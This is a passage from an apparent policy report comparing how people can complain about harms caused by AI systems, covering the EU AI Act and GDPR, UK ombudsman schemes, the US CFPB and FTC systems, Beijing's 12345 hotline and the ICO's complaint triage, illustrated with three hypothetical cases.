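A complaint must also allege a breach of the Act, and the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a complaint can allege one of the nine banned practices that the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists, or a breach of the transparency rules that took effect in August 2026. An applicant could complain now about an employer that used AI to read candidates' emotions in a video interview, if the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces extends to recruitment. The applicant in case A, who received an ordinary CV score, could not yet complain under the high-risk rules.

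Data protection law gives complainants more rights. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can complain to the data protection authority where they live or work, or where the breach happened. The authority must look into the complaint to an appropriate extent and tell the person the outcome. If it has not dealt with the complaint or reported any progress within three months, the person can take the authority to court. They can also sue the organisation for compensation. A person can make both complaints about the same system, but for now the data protection complaint is usually more useful.

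The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may apply to the company that made the software as well as the employer using it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it to decide whether to enter a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores CVs for employers, which would then have its own duties to the applicant.

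### Rights bodies and the AI Office

Equality bodies and data protection authorities often have the legal mandate to deal with a harm but not the technical information. Article 77 of the EU AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation the Act requires for high-risk systems, if they need it for their work. If the documents do not show whether somebody's rights were infringed, such a body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

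Individuals cannot use Article 77 themselves and have to persuade one of these bodies to do so. In case A, an equality body that received one applicant's complaint could use Article 77 to look at how the software company tested the tool for bias, and what it found would matter to applicants at every employer that uses the tool. Before December 2027, though, there may be little documentation to obtain.

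The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising many AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both the model and the system. The AI Office would generally supervise a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, while a national authority would generally supervise a similar chatbot built on another company's model. A user may not be able to tell which kind of chatbot they are using, and therefore which authority can act on their complaint.

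The Act explicitly allows companies that build products on a general-purpose model to complain to the AI Office, but it has no matching provision for members of the public. They can rely on Article 85 instead. The AI Office takes the place of the national authority for the systems it supervises, so a complaint about one of those systems should logically go to the AI Office. If the AI Office handled the complaint badly, the complainant could turn to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but cannot award compensation.

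### Denmark's missing complaint route

A right to complain to an authority is of little use until the country has named that authority. The AI Act's transparency rules, including the duty to label certain deepfakes, took effect on 2 August 2026. Four days later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in a Danish newspaper, reported that Denmark had not decided which authorities would supervise the rules. The previous government had introduced a bill to name them, but it lapsed when an election was held in March. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

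Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a person who came across an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry also objected, saying that companies cannot postpone compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to expect an authority that can advise them.

Denmark already had an authority for complaints about banned AI practices. The country's digital agency had that role under an earlier law, in force since August 2025, and in September it announced that it had finished its first inspections (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The person with the unlabelled deepfake, however, had to wait for the supervision bill.

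A separate bill, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forslag til lov om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026), was out for consultation until 12 October, but it deals with public bodies' use of AI to process personal data. Closing the gap that Busse described still depends on the supervision bill, which the ministry had promised for the parliamentary year that began in October. In the meantime, people who appear in a deepfake can complain to the data protection authority about the use of their image, but those who were only deceived by it usually cannot.

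### The three cases in an EU country

The applicant in case A would do best to start with both the national equality body and the data protection authority, which can make the employer explain how it used the score. EU directives that member states had to put into national law by June 2026 set minimum standards for equality bodies, which must be able to help victims and offer a way to settle disputes out of court. Compensation would usually come from a settlement or a labour court. From December 2027 the applicant could also complain to the market surveillance authority, which could act against the software company directly.

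The parent in case B would appeal against the decision under national law, usually to the department and then to a court or tribunal, and could complain to the national ombudsman about poor treatment. The parent could also ask the data protection authority to have the record corrected. The GDPR covers automated processing of personal data, so the parent would not first have to establish whether the software that caused the error counts as AI.

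The saver in case C is little better off in the EU than in Britain. A chatbot that gives investment tips is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and bad advice does not in itself break the Act. The AI Office or a national authority could act if the company had failed to tell users that they were dealing with a machine, but the saver knew it was a machine. Financial ombudsmen in EU countries mostly handle complaints about financial firms. A new EU directive on defective products, which covers software that goes on the market from 9 December 2026, allows people to claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for money lost on a bad investment. The saver would have to sue the company under national contract or negligence law.

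## How ombudsman schemes work and how well they perform

If the saver in case C had used a chatbot in a bank's app, and it had told the saver to put the whole £10,000 into one speculative fund, the Financial Ombudsman Service could have dealt with the complaint.

### A complaint about a bank's chatbot

The saver has to complain to the bank first. The bank normally has eight weeks to send a final response, which must explain how to contact the ombudsman. If the bank rejects the complaint, the saver usually has six months to take it to the ombudsman. The saver can also go to the ombudsman if the eight weeks pass without a final response. Firms resolve most complaints themselves, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *New measures to modernise and transform the UK redress system* (2026).

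An investigator at the ombudsman service gathers evidence from both sides. Here the bank would hold nearly all of it, including the chatbot conversation, what the bank knew about the saver's finances, and any risk warning the app displayed. The service can legally require the bank to hand this evidence over. The investigator then sends both sides a first assessment of whether the bank acted fairly and, if not, how it should put things right. If both sides accept the assessment, the case ends. If either disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision.

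The ombudsman has to decide what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, which is a looser test than a court would apply. The ombudsman considers the law, the regulator's rules and guidance, industry codes and, where appropriate, good industry practice. The FCA's rules require firms to recommend investments that are suitable for the customer, so the ombudsman would ask whether one speculative fund was suitable for somebody with these savings and this attitude to risk.

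From June 2027, changes to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) rules should give firms more confidence to offer "limited scope" advice, which considers only some of a customer's circumstances. The ombudsman will take the limited scope into account when it judges complaints, according to the FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice*, although its decisions remain independent. Banks may well want chatbots to give such advice, and a saver who receives it could find it harder to show that the bank should have asked more questions.

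If the saver wins, the ombudsman can order the bank to compensate them for the loss and for distress and inconvenience. For complaints made since 1 April 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service can award up to £455,000 for a firm's actions on or after 1 April 2019, and up to £205,000 for earlier actions. It can recommend a larger payment but cannot enforce it.

The decision binds the bank only if the saver accepts it. A court can then enforce it, but the saver probably cannot sue for any remaining loss. A saver who rejects the decision can still go to court. The bank cannot appeal merely because it disagrees with the ombudsman's judgement, and can only ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful.

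The saver pays nothing at any stage. Financial firms fund the service through an annual levy and case fees. A firm generally owes the fee for a case even if it wins, although its first few cases each year are free. A bank therefore has some reason to settle a small complaint before it reaches the ombudsman.

### The reforms of August 2026

The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising the Redress System* (2026), a policy statement published in August, changed parts of this process after a consultation that drew 92 responses. Since 1 October the service has had wider powers to dismiss a complaint without deciding who was right, for example when the complaint is purely about how an investment performed. It might dismiss a complaint from a saver who wrote only that the fund had lost money, but should not dismiss one from a saver who wrote that the chatbot had recommended an unsuitable fund.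 The service intends to use this power only where nothing suggests that the investment was unsuitable or that something went wrong in the sale.

The service can also dismiss a complaint that belongs in court, for example because it raises a new legal question. The service used this existing power fewer than 300 times in 2024/25, but AI is likely to raise new legal questions, such as whether a chatbot's answer counts as financial advice. The service can also dismiss a complaint that a regulator or the police are already dealing with. Some respondents feared that it would send people to bodies that investigate firms but do not compensate anyone. The service replied that it would look at each case, and that it sometimes cannot reach a fair decision until an official investigation has finished.

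The service's draft guidance would have let it dismiss a complaint if the person had suffered no "material" financial loss, distress or inconvenience. In the final rules, the service dropped "material" for financial loss, because a sum that one household would hardly notice may matter a great deal to another. This could be important for AI harms, since a faulty system can take a small amount from each of a very large number of customers.

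The service rarely dismisses complaints. It resolved more than 225,000 in 2024/25 and dismissed just over 1,000 of them. Far more, around 23,000, ended because the complainant withdrew or gave up, though some of these people may have settled with the firm or realised that they had no case.

The other main reform, a planned registration stage, may affect that number. Staff at the service will check that a complaint is ready before they investigate it. When important information arrives late, the first assessment takes over three weeks longer on average, and in around 500 cases a year the service asks for more information at least ten times. The service began piloting the stage on fraud and scam cases in October, and the law firm HSF Kramer does not expect formal rules before April 2027. More people may give up as a result. In a YouGov survey, around a quarter of respondents said that being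 asked for information earlier could make them less likely to pursue a complaint.

The August statement also confirmed that ombudsmen should judge a firm by the standards that applied when it acted. Firms and consumer groups broadly accepted this, but they disagreed about a proposal to stop ombudsmen from considering good industry practice. Firms wanted the certainty of formal rules, but consumer groups replied that rules do not cover every kind of harm.

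The consumer groups' argument is particularly strong for AI, because good practice often develops before a regulator writes it down. If most banks tested their chatbots on thousands of difficult questions before releasing them, an ombudsman could fault a bank that hadn't, even if no rule required the tests. The service has kept good industry practice in the test while Parliament considers the government's own plans to change the test. The bill had passed the House of Lords and was in the Commons on 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

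The Financial Ombudsman Service announced that it is also lowering the interest it adds to some awards, from 8% to one percentage point above the Bank of England's average base rate. Complainants will still recover their actual losses, but firms will pay less for delays.

### Ombudsmen who can only recommend

Public bodies usually follow the recommendations of the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, but they can refuse. In March 2024 the ombudsman reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising. It recommended payments of £1,000 to £2,950 to those affected, and put the report before Parliament because it doubted that the department would comply. The government apologised that December but refused to pay.

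The pension case also shows why governments have not given this ombudsman binding powers. The payments would have cost between £3.5 billion and £10.5 billion, and one can reasonably argue that ministers who answer to Parliament should make a decision of that size. The argument is much weaker in case B, where the parent might want an apology and a few hundred pounds.

One advantage of the power to recommend is that it can help people other than the complainant. The Financial Ombudsman Service can order the bank to compensate the saver, but its order does not make the bank repair the chatbot for everyone else. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can recommend that a department change its procedures. If the department in case B agreed to check a claimant's travel records by hand before stopping payments, other families would benefit too.

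### Schemes that firms can leave

Outside a few regulated sectors, a firm can usually choose whether to join an ombudsman scheme. The Motor Ombudsman, for example, covers only the garages and dealers that sign up, and the Dispute Resolution Ombudsman only the home improvement traders that do. Ombudsman schemes are a form of alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means settling a dispute without a court. Other forms include mediation, where a neutral person helps the two sides agree, and arbitration, where a neutral person decides.

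Ryanair left its scheme, AviationADR, in 2018, according to Which?'s *Strengthening ADR frameworks* (2025). Passengers had claimed compensation for flights disrupted by staff strikes, and AviationADR ruled against the airline in a number of cases. The Civil Aviation Authority also thought the passengers were entitled to compensation. Ryanair disagreed and ended its agreement with the scheme, so later passengers had to pursue their claims in court. Other airlines had also opted out, and Which? estimated in 2021 that around 20% of UK air passengers were not covered by any scheme. The government has since said it intends to make airlines join a scheme for delays and cancellations.

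| | Financial Ombudsman Service | Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | Typical voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the organisation take part? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it free for the person complaining? | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Does a decision bind the organisation? | Yes, if the customer accepts it | No | Usually, if the firm is a member |
| Can it demand records? | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | Only under its membership rules |
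| What if the organisation refuses to comply? | A court can enforce the award | The ombudsman can report to Parliament | The scheme can expel the firm |

### Evidence from many schemes

The broadest comparison of British schemes, *Confusion, gaps, and overlaps*, dates from 2017. Queen Margaret University and the University of Westminster produced it for the charity Citizens Advice. Gill, Creutzfeldt and colleagues counted 147 consumer alternative dispute resolution (ADR) schemes, whereas the Office of Fair Trading had found 95 in 2010. They compared 11 schemes in detail and interviewed 37 people who had recently used one. YouGov also polled 2,109 adults, but only 34 had ever used ADR.

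Much of the growth followed an EU directive that Britain implemented in 2015. The directive required the government to ensure that a scheme existed for almost every kind of consumer dispute. The British regulations required traders who could not settle a complaint to tell the customer about an approved scheme, but did not require them to use it. A trader could therefore send a customer a letter that named a scheme and said the trader would not take part.

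The new schemes widened coverage but made it harder to choose a scheme. Gill and colleagues named 21 schemes for home maintenance and improvement alone. One interviewee remembered that a company's complaints procedure listed three or four organisations and did not make clear which was the ombudsman. The National Audit Office found similar confusion over public service ombudsmen.

Overlaps between schemes can confuse people and also affect the outcome of their complaints. A driver who buys a faulty car on hire purchase may be able to complain about the dealer to the Motor Ombudsman and about the lender to the Financial Ombudsman Service. If the Motor Ombudsman has already decided that the dealer need not take the car back, the Financial Ombudsman Service may now dismiss the second complaint. The driver's first choice of scheme could therefore settle the matter, even if the driver did not know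 how the schemes differ.

Most people who reached a scheme in the 2017 study found it easy to use. Of the interviewees whose cases went through ADR, 30% got everything they wanted, 49% got some of it and 21% got nothing. Several said the process was easy for them because they had kept good records, and that other people might struggle. The sample leaned towards people with time to do this, since 62% were over 55 and nearly half were retired. A larger government survey from 2018, cited by Which?, found a similar pattern. About 70% of ADR users were over 50, 69% were men and 66% had a degree.

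It is less clear which schemes perform best. Gill and colleagues found that the larger schemes with a basis in law did better on most measures, and the Financial Ombudsman Service did particularly well. But it was by far the largest, with 4,500 staff, so its resources may explain its results as much as compulsory membership does. Four of the 11 schemes could not say how many complaints within their remit they had resolved. Few tracked the people they sent elsewhere, so most could not tell whether those people found the right scheme.

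Which?, a consumer organisation, reached similar conclusions in October 2025. It campaigns for compulsory ombudsman schemes and chose its evidence to support that case, and some of the evidence is old. Its headline figure, that only 20% of people recognise the term ADR, comes from a 2018 Citizens Advice document. The figure also understates awareness, because people may know about ombudsmen without knowing the jargon. In the 2017 YouGov poll, 15% had heard of "alternative dispute resolution" but 77% said they knew what an ombudsman scheme was. Over 90% of people had heard of the Financial Ombudsman Service, although the figure was 65% among those aged 18 to 24.

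Whether a firm tells a customer about the scheme during a dispute may matter more than general awareness of it. Only a small minority of the people Gill and colleagues interviewed remembered the business telling them about it. According to Which?, Ofcom found in 2025 that the share of telecoms customers told about ADR could be as low as 19%, even though telecoms firms must belong to a scheme.

Which? also objects to uneven oversight. The FCA oversees the one ombudsman scheme in finance, while the Chartered Trading Standards Institute alone had to approve and monitor schemes across all the unregulated sectors. The government revoked the regulations behind this arrangement in April 2026. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for stricter accreditation of schemes, but it still lets several schemes compete in one sector and does not generally require traders to join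 one.

The evidence for compulsory membership is the strongest. In the 2018 government survey, 70% of the consumers who went to court without trying ADR said the trader had refused to take part. Even a free, quick and expert scheme cannot help consumers in that position. Having one scheme per sector is more debatable. Competition may keep schemes' costs down and their standards up, but schemes also compete for the firms that pay them, and a firm may prefer a scheme that rules in its favour. Gill and colleagues recommended a single provider in each regulated sector, chosen by regular competitive tender. In other sectors, they thought competing schemes might be acceptable if consumers could complain to all of them through one entry point.

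### Which AI complaints an ombudsman can handle

The case of the bank's chatbot meets all these conditions. The bank has to belong to the scheme, hand over its records and obey the decision, while the saver has only one scheme to find and pays nothing. The ombudsman could decide that the chatbot's advice was unsuitable without understanding how the chatbot works. Ombudsmen have judged human advisers' advice by what the adviser knew and recommended, without being able to observe the adviser's thinking.

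The ombudsman can hold the bank responsible for the chatbot's advice to customers even if the bank bought the chatbot from a software company, and the bank can try to recover the money from that supplier. But the supplier is not a party to the complaint, so the ombudsman may see only the test results that the bank holds. This is unlikely to prevent redress for the saver, but it makes it harder to find out whether the same fault affects other banks.

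Other complaints depend more on how the system reached its decision. If a bank's software refuses somebody a loan, the refusal alone does not show whether the software used a wrong income figure or assessed the risk sensibly. The ombudsman would need to know which information the software used and how much weight it gave each item. Discrimination is harder still to detect, because a decision that looks reasonable on its own may be part of a pattern that is visible only across many customers.

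The ombudsman service seems to expect this difficulty. In its February 2026 response to an FCA review of AI in financial services, it encouraged the FCA to set clear expectations that firms explain to the ombudsman and the customer how AI contributed to an outcome (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). It also wanted clarity about what records firms should keep and how a customer can reach a human. The ombudsman can demand records, but this power is of little use if a firm never made them.

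The ombudsman cannot consider a complaint from the original saver in case C, who used a general-purpose chatbot, whatever the size of the loss or the quality of the advice. The service told the FCA that financial "advice" from unregulated AI platforms falls outside its remit. In March, its chief operating officer wrote in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) that people who receive such advice are "unlikely to be able to rely on" the service if the advice turns out to be wrong.

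An AI company could join a private scheme voluntarily, but it could also leave after losing a few cases, as Ryanair did. Requiring it to join would mean deciding which sector it belongs to, and having a separate scheme for each subject people ask an AI about would cause the same confusion as in home improvement. This is one reason some people have proposed an ombudsman just for AI.

### Why there are so few complaints about firms' AI

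The Financial Ombudsman Service also told the FCA that it was receiving "very few complaints about a firm's use of AI", although around three-quarters of UK financial firms now use AI. Harris wrote the following month that the number remained low, but neither statement included a figure. The service received 53,600 cases of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026/27, according to its announcement, and many people now use AI to write to it.

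The low number may mean that firms' AI does little harm. The three-quarters figure is a share of firms, not of decisions, so a bank that uses AI to summarise meetings may count the same as one that uses it to refuse loans. Firms may also use most of their AI where customers never encounter it, or have staff check its output.

But the service may be recording complaints about AI as ordinary complaints about loans or insurance, because customers did not know that AI was involved. The service has asked firms to explain AI's part in their decisions, which suggests that they do not always do so now. Even if AI contributed to thousands of the decisions that people complained about last year, and the service upheld many of those complaints, it could still have seen "very few" about AI.

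Some complaints may never reach the ombudsman. Firms may prefer to settle complaints that would require them to explain an algorithm, as the employer in case A might. The ombudsman service also warned that firms increasingly use AI to sort customers' queries, and that rigid or opaque systems could filter out unusual cases and vulnerable people. It offered no evidence that this had reduced the number of complaints. Other complaints may be delayed, since a customer who took a chatbot's advice on a pension this year might not discover the mistake until retirement.

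The ombudsman service may be unable to help the people with the clearest complaints about AI. Someone who loses money by following a general-purpose chatbot's advice knows that AI was involved. Citizens Advice has reported problems with people getting financial "advice" from AI, but people who check the ombudsman's remit may never contact the ombudsman.

Nobody can tell from the number of complaints labelled as AI which of these explanations are right, but the service could test some of them. It could take a random sample of, say, 500 recent complaints about refused loans, rejected insurance claims and blocked payments, and ask each firm whether AI had contributed to the decision. If AI had contributed in five cases, firms' AI probably accounts for few of the complaints that reach the service, but if it had contributed in 200, the service has been handling many complaints involving AI without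 knowing it. The sample would still miss people who gave up, settled with the firm or used a chatbot outside the service's remit.

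## Receiving, referring and sorting complaints

The saver in case C, who lost money on a general-purpose chatbot's advice, may write to the Financial Ombudsman Service without knowing that it cannot help. Staff there must then choose between signposting, which means telling the saver where else to go, and referral, which means passing the complaint to a body that can handle it. Another option is a single entry point, one office that accepts every complaint and sends each to the competent authority. The choice matters because around a third of the people who contact a British public service ombudsman go to the wrong one first.

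### Signposting, referral and single entry points

Signposting takes the least work for a public body. The ICO explains in its *Data protection framework* that it does not handle complaints that should have gone to another regulator. If the parent in case B tells the ICO only that the child benefit has stopped, the ICO can advise the parent to ask the department to reconsider, and then close its file. But the parent normally has one month from the department's decision to make that request. If the ICO takes five weeks to reply, the parent has to persuade the department to accept a late request.

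Dutch law gives people more protection. A public body that receives a letter clearly meant for another body must forward it without delay and tell the sender. If the letter is an objection or an appeal, the date it reached the wrong body generally determines whether it met the deadline. Danish law also requires public bodies to forward misdirected letters as far as possible. But in August 2026 Denmark had not yet named an authority for complaints about unlabelled deepfakes, so a body that received one would have had nowhere to forward it.

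Many AI complaints do not clearly belong to one body. The applicant in case A could complain to the ICO about an automated decision and to the EHRC about discrimination. If someone forwards the letter only to the ICO, the discrimination complaint may never be considered.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, creates something close to a single entry point. Users complain to a co-ordinator in their own country, who must pass on any complaint that another authority there is responsible for. Under the GDPR, the authority that receives a complaint stays involved for longer. Somebody in Vienna who complains about a company based in Dublin hears from the Austrian authority throughout, although the Irish one leads the investigation. Some of these cases have taken years. An EU regulation that applies from April 2027 will generally give the lead authority 15 months.

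| | Signposting | Duty to refer | Single entry point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the file? | The complainant | The second body | The competent authority, and ideally the entry point too |
| Who must answer? | Nobody, until the person complains again | The second body | The competent authority, sometimes through the entry point |
| By when? | No deadline, while the person's own time limits may run out | The second body's usual deadline | A deadline that can run from the first contact |
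| How does a complaint get lost? | The person gives up | Each body thinks the other is responsible | It waits in a queue, or staff send it to the wrong authority |

With a single entry point, staff find the right body for each complaint, and because they do this every day, they should be better at it than the parent in case B. But they also have to keep each case open until the person who complained gets an answer. If they close a case once they have referred it, they won't notice when nobody replies.

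### Legal limits on passing a complaint on

A complaint usually contains personal data, and often sensitive data. The applicant in case A might mention her ethnicity, and the parent in case B might mention a child's illness. British data protection law does not prevent one authority from sending a complaint to another. A public body can often rely on its official functions as the legal basis, so it may not need the person's consent. But it must send only what the recipient needs, be open with the person about how it uses the data, and meet extra conditions for sensitive data.

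Secrecy laws that apply to particular regulators can be a bigger obstacle. ICO staff commit an offence if they knowingly disclose non-public information about an identifiable person or business without lawful authority. Complainants can authorise the disclosure of their own details by consenting, and disclosure can also be lawful if the ICO's own work requires it. The FCA generally cannot disclose confidential information it receives without the consent of both whoever supplied it and whoever it concerns, unless a legal exception applies. If the saver complained to the FCA about the chatbot company, the saver could agree to share the letter but could not consent on the company's behalf. Without the company's consent, the FCA would need an exception that covered the body it wanted to send the letter to.

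Most of the difficulty would go away if the complaint form asked for permission to pass the complaint on and the law had an exception for each likely recipient. Removing names makes sharing easier, and complaints without names can still be counted. But a complaint from a person who wants redress has to include their name, because the body receiving the complaint needs to know whose benefit to restore.

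### How the US financial bureau forwards complaints

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces consumer finance law, runs one of the largest systems for forwarding complaints. A person chooses a product and a company on an online form, describes what happened and says what would resolve the problem. The bureau then sends the complaint to the company, refers it to another agency or rejects it.

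According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), in 2025 the bureau sent 90% of complaints to companies, referred 3% (about 200,000) to other agencies and found 7% not actionable. It sent 97% of the complaints bound for companies within a day. A company has 15 calendar days to reply, or 60 if it first sends an interim explanation. It then closes the complaint under one of several headings, such as "closed with monetary relief" or "closed with explanation" (the consumer got only a reply). The bureau monitors the replies but does not decide who was right.

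Companies replied on time to 99.6% of the complaints they received in 2025, though a prompt refusal counts as a timely reply. They closed 53% of complaints with only an explanation and 37% with relief other than money, such as a corrected credit report. Fewer than 1% of complaints led to a payment.

These averages mostly reflect complaints about credit reports, which made up 88% of the complaints the bureau received. Consumers got money in 10% of complaints about bank accounts and 12% of those about credit cards. Companies failed to respond on time to 31% of complaints about student loans.

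The Consumer Federation of America (2025), a campaign group, argues that companies now refuse more often because they realise the bureau "has lost its bite". In *New Yorkers Abandoned* (2026), the federation reports that the share of New Yorkers' complaints that led to relief fell from 46% to 34% after the bureau's leadership changed. The fall could be due to the bureau being less willing to act, or to an increase in weak complaints, which would lower the rate even if companies treated good complaints as they did before.

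Complaints to the bureau rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 994,000 in 2021, 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. These totals leave out duplicates that the bureau or the companies identified.

In June 2026 the CFPB announced several changes to cope with the number of complaints. People who open an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and a new notice tells them to dispute a credit report with the credit agency before complaining to the bureau. American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that people must also attest that their complaint is true, and that the three big credit agencies had influenced such changes. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center objects that the law that created the bureau does not require people to go to a credit agency first, according to the National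 Association of Consumer Advocates' *Trump Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes steps to reduce the number*.

The bureau also redefined its backlog to include only complaints that have waited more than 30 days. There is a case for separating new complaints from older ones, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026) points out that the change could affect how people discuss delays, since the backlog can now shrink without anyone getting a faster answer.

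### What the public lost in August 2026

The CFPB used to publish many consumers' own descriptions of their problems in a public database. It stopped on 14 August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026). The bureau argues that the descriptions are unverified, give only one side and needlessly harm companies' reputations. It has put the old ones in an online reading room. The law still requires the bureau to maintain the database, and it still shares complaints with other federal and state agencies.

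Readers could use the stories as leads, although the bureau is right that nobody had checked them. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, writes that the complaints helped inform several investigations by ProPublica, the news organisation that published the article. The stories are particularly useful for finding problems with AI because a customer who picks "credit card" from a menu may mention a chatbot only in the free text. The bureau quoted such complaints in a 2023 report on banks' chatbots, some of which had trapped customers in repetitive loops. To do the same with complaints from this autumn, an outsider would have to ask the bureau for the text.

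### How Consumer Sentinel shares reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across much of the US economy, runs a database called Consumer Sentinel. Someone who has lost money to fraud, for example, can report it on the FTC's website and get advice on what to do next. The FTC adds the report to Sentinel, which also takes in reports from other bodies, including the CFPB. Federal, state and local enforcement agencies that have signed up can search the database for reports about a company or type of scam. The public can see the totals but not the individual reports.

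Sentinel took in about 6.5 million reports in 2024, and nobody is required to answer them. The FTC does not resolve individual reports, although it sometimes sends people refunds after it wins a case. The CFPB contributes its complaints to Sentinel, so adding the two totals would count some people twice. Large numbers of spurious complaints to the CFPB can also end up in Sentinel.

If an American saver lost money in the same way as the one in case C after using a bank's chatbot, the CFPB could forward a complaint to the bank, which would have to reply. With a general-purpose chatbot, there might be no financial company to forward it to. A report to the FTC would get the saver no reply from the chatbot's provider, but an investigator in a state attorney general's office might find it alongside 50 others about the same provider. The CFPB's system is therefore better for a person who wants an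 answer, and Sentinel is better for an investigator who wants to find other victims, though neither gives the saver a decision on the complaint.

### Beijing's 12345 hotline

Beijing residents can call one number, 12345, about almost any local problem, from a broken lift to an unpaid wage. Since January 2019 the city has sent many of these calls straight to the neighbourhood office responsible, and others to a city department or a state-owned company. Staff later phone callers to ask whether the office contacted them, whether it solved the problem and whether they are satisfied. The city uses the answers to score and rank the offices.

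According to official figures, the share of problems that callers described as solved rose from 53% in January 2019 to 75% that December, and satisfaction rose from 65% to 87%. By 2023 both figures were above 95%. An official whose superiors see the ranking has a strong reason to return a call, a reason that British signposting does not provide.

But the official also has a strong reason to improve the score in other ways. Chinese accounts of the scheme describe officials who begged callers for a good rating or gave in to unreasonable demands. Offices also lost points over problems they had no power to solve, and the city later excluded some kinds of demand from the scores. The offices' rankings and the measure of the scheme's success come from the same phone calls, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was real. An independent body could phone a random sample of callers and keep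 their answers out of the ranking.

A similar target for AI complaints might lead a department to restore benefits to everyone who complains but leave the faulty data match running. The department would score very well on the target while families who did not complain would still lose their money.

### How the ICO sorts complaints

Most complaint bodies have to sort the complaints they receive because they cannot investigate them all. When the ICO (2025) consulted on a new approach in August 2025, it had no dedicated team for sorting complaints and no consistent criteria. Under the framework it introduced in February 2026, staff first check that a complaint concerns personal data. They then decide whether to look into it in more detail or only record it "for information purposes".

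When deciding whether to take a complaint further, ICO staff consider how much harm the problem caused or is likely to cause, and whether it significantly affected anyone (particularly children and others who need extra support) or seriously affected a substantial number of people. They also ask whether people had to give the organisation their data, whether the issue is one of the ICO's priorities, and whether an inquiry would be in the public interest or lead to significant improvements. They are less likely to go further if the organisation is already fixing the problem or seems to have obeyed the law. A complainant who disagrees with the outcome can ask for a review, which should take no more than 30 days.

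The ICO divides harm into low, moderate and high. In one example from its *Harm in complaints*, an organisation wrongly records that an employee has a criminal conviction and tells a potential employer. If the organisation corrects the record within a month, the ICO would consider the harm moderate, even though the employee suffers significant stress. The harm could be high if the employee lost a job because of the error.

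The parent in case B should do fairly well under these criteria. Families have to give the government their data to get the benefit, and a family that cannot pay the rent has suffered serious harm. The applicant in case A has a harder task. The tool may have rejected thousands of people, which would count in the applicant's favour, but one applicant cannot show this. The applicant's best hope may be the ICO's existing interest in automated recruitment. The saver in case C would probably fail at the first check, because bad investment advice is not in itself a data protection problem.

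The ICO also plans to learn from the complaints that it only records. It will count complaints about each organisation and review any organisation that receives 12 in a month, according to MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026). Reaching 12 will not automatically lead to action. The ICO's *The proposed ‘threshold approach’* reports that 54% of consultation respondents supported the general idea and 32% disagreed. Some feared that small organisations would never reach the threshold and that others would manage their complaints to stay just below it. The ICO replied that it planned to use one threshold for all organisations but was exploring ways to avoid overlooking smaller ones.

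Counting complaints by organisation works badly in case A. If 200 employers use the same faulty tool and the ICO receives three complaints a month about each, it will receive 600 a month in total, but no employer will reach 12. The software company will not reach 12 either, unless applicants know its name and complain about it.

### The criticism of June 2026

In June 2026, the campaign groups Good Law Project and Open Rights Group threatened the ICO with legal action. Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) accuses the regulator of "brushing aside" complaints from the public. It says the ICO received nearly 40,000 complaints in the previous year and issued two fines. Over six years, the ICO received more than 220,000 complaints and issued fewer than seven fines a year on average, or less than one fine for every 5,000 complaints.

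Fines are a poor measure of what happens to complaints, since the ICO can also get an organisation to hand over or correct somebody's data. Good Law Project also says that the ICO shelves complaints if it considers the harm low or moderate, but under the framework a complaint about moderate harm can still qualify if it affects many people or raises a new issue. These flexible criteria make decisions hard to predict or challenge. Open Rights Group's *ORG response to Consultation on the ICO’s approach* calls phrases such as "high level of harm" and "substantial number of people" vague and arbitrary.

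In Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, a spokesperson defended the ICO by saying that complaints were at a record high and that it must concentrate on those with the greatest risk of harm. The *Executive summary* of the ICO's consultation adds that, unlike many complaint bodies, the ICO does not get more money when it gets more complaints.

The figures only partly support this defence. The ICO received 42,315 complaints in 2024/25, up from 31,008 in 2020/21 but less than 2% more than the 41,661 it received in 2018/19. Complaints may well rise further. Local Government Lawyer reported that the ICO had forecast between 45,000 and 55,000 if the trend continued. Under their new legal duty, organisations must acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days, according to the ICO's *New data protection complaints law now in force* (2026). Organisations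 might therefore settle more complaints early, but Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework* reports that the ICO expects a significant increase in the number it receives.

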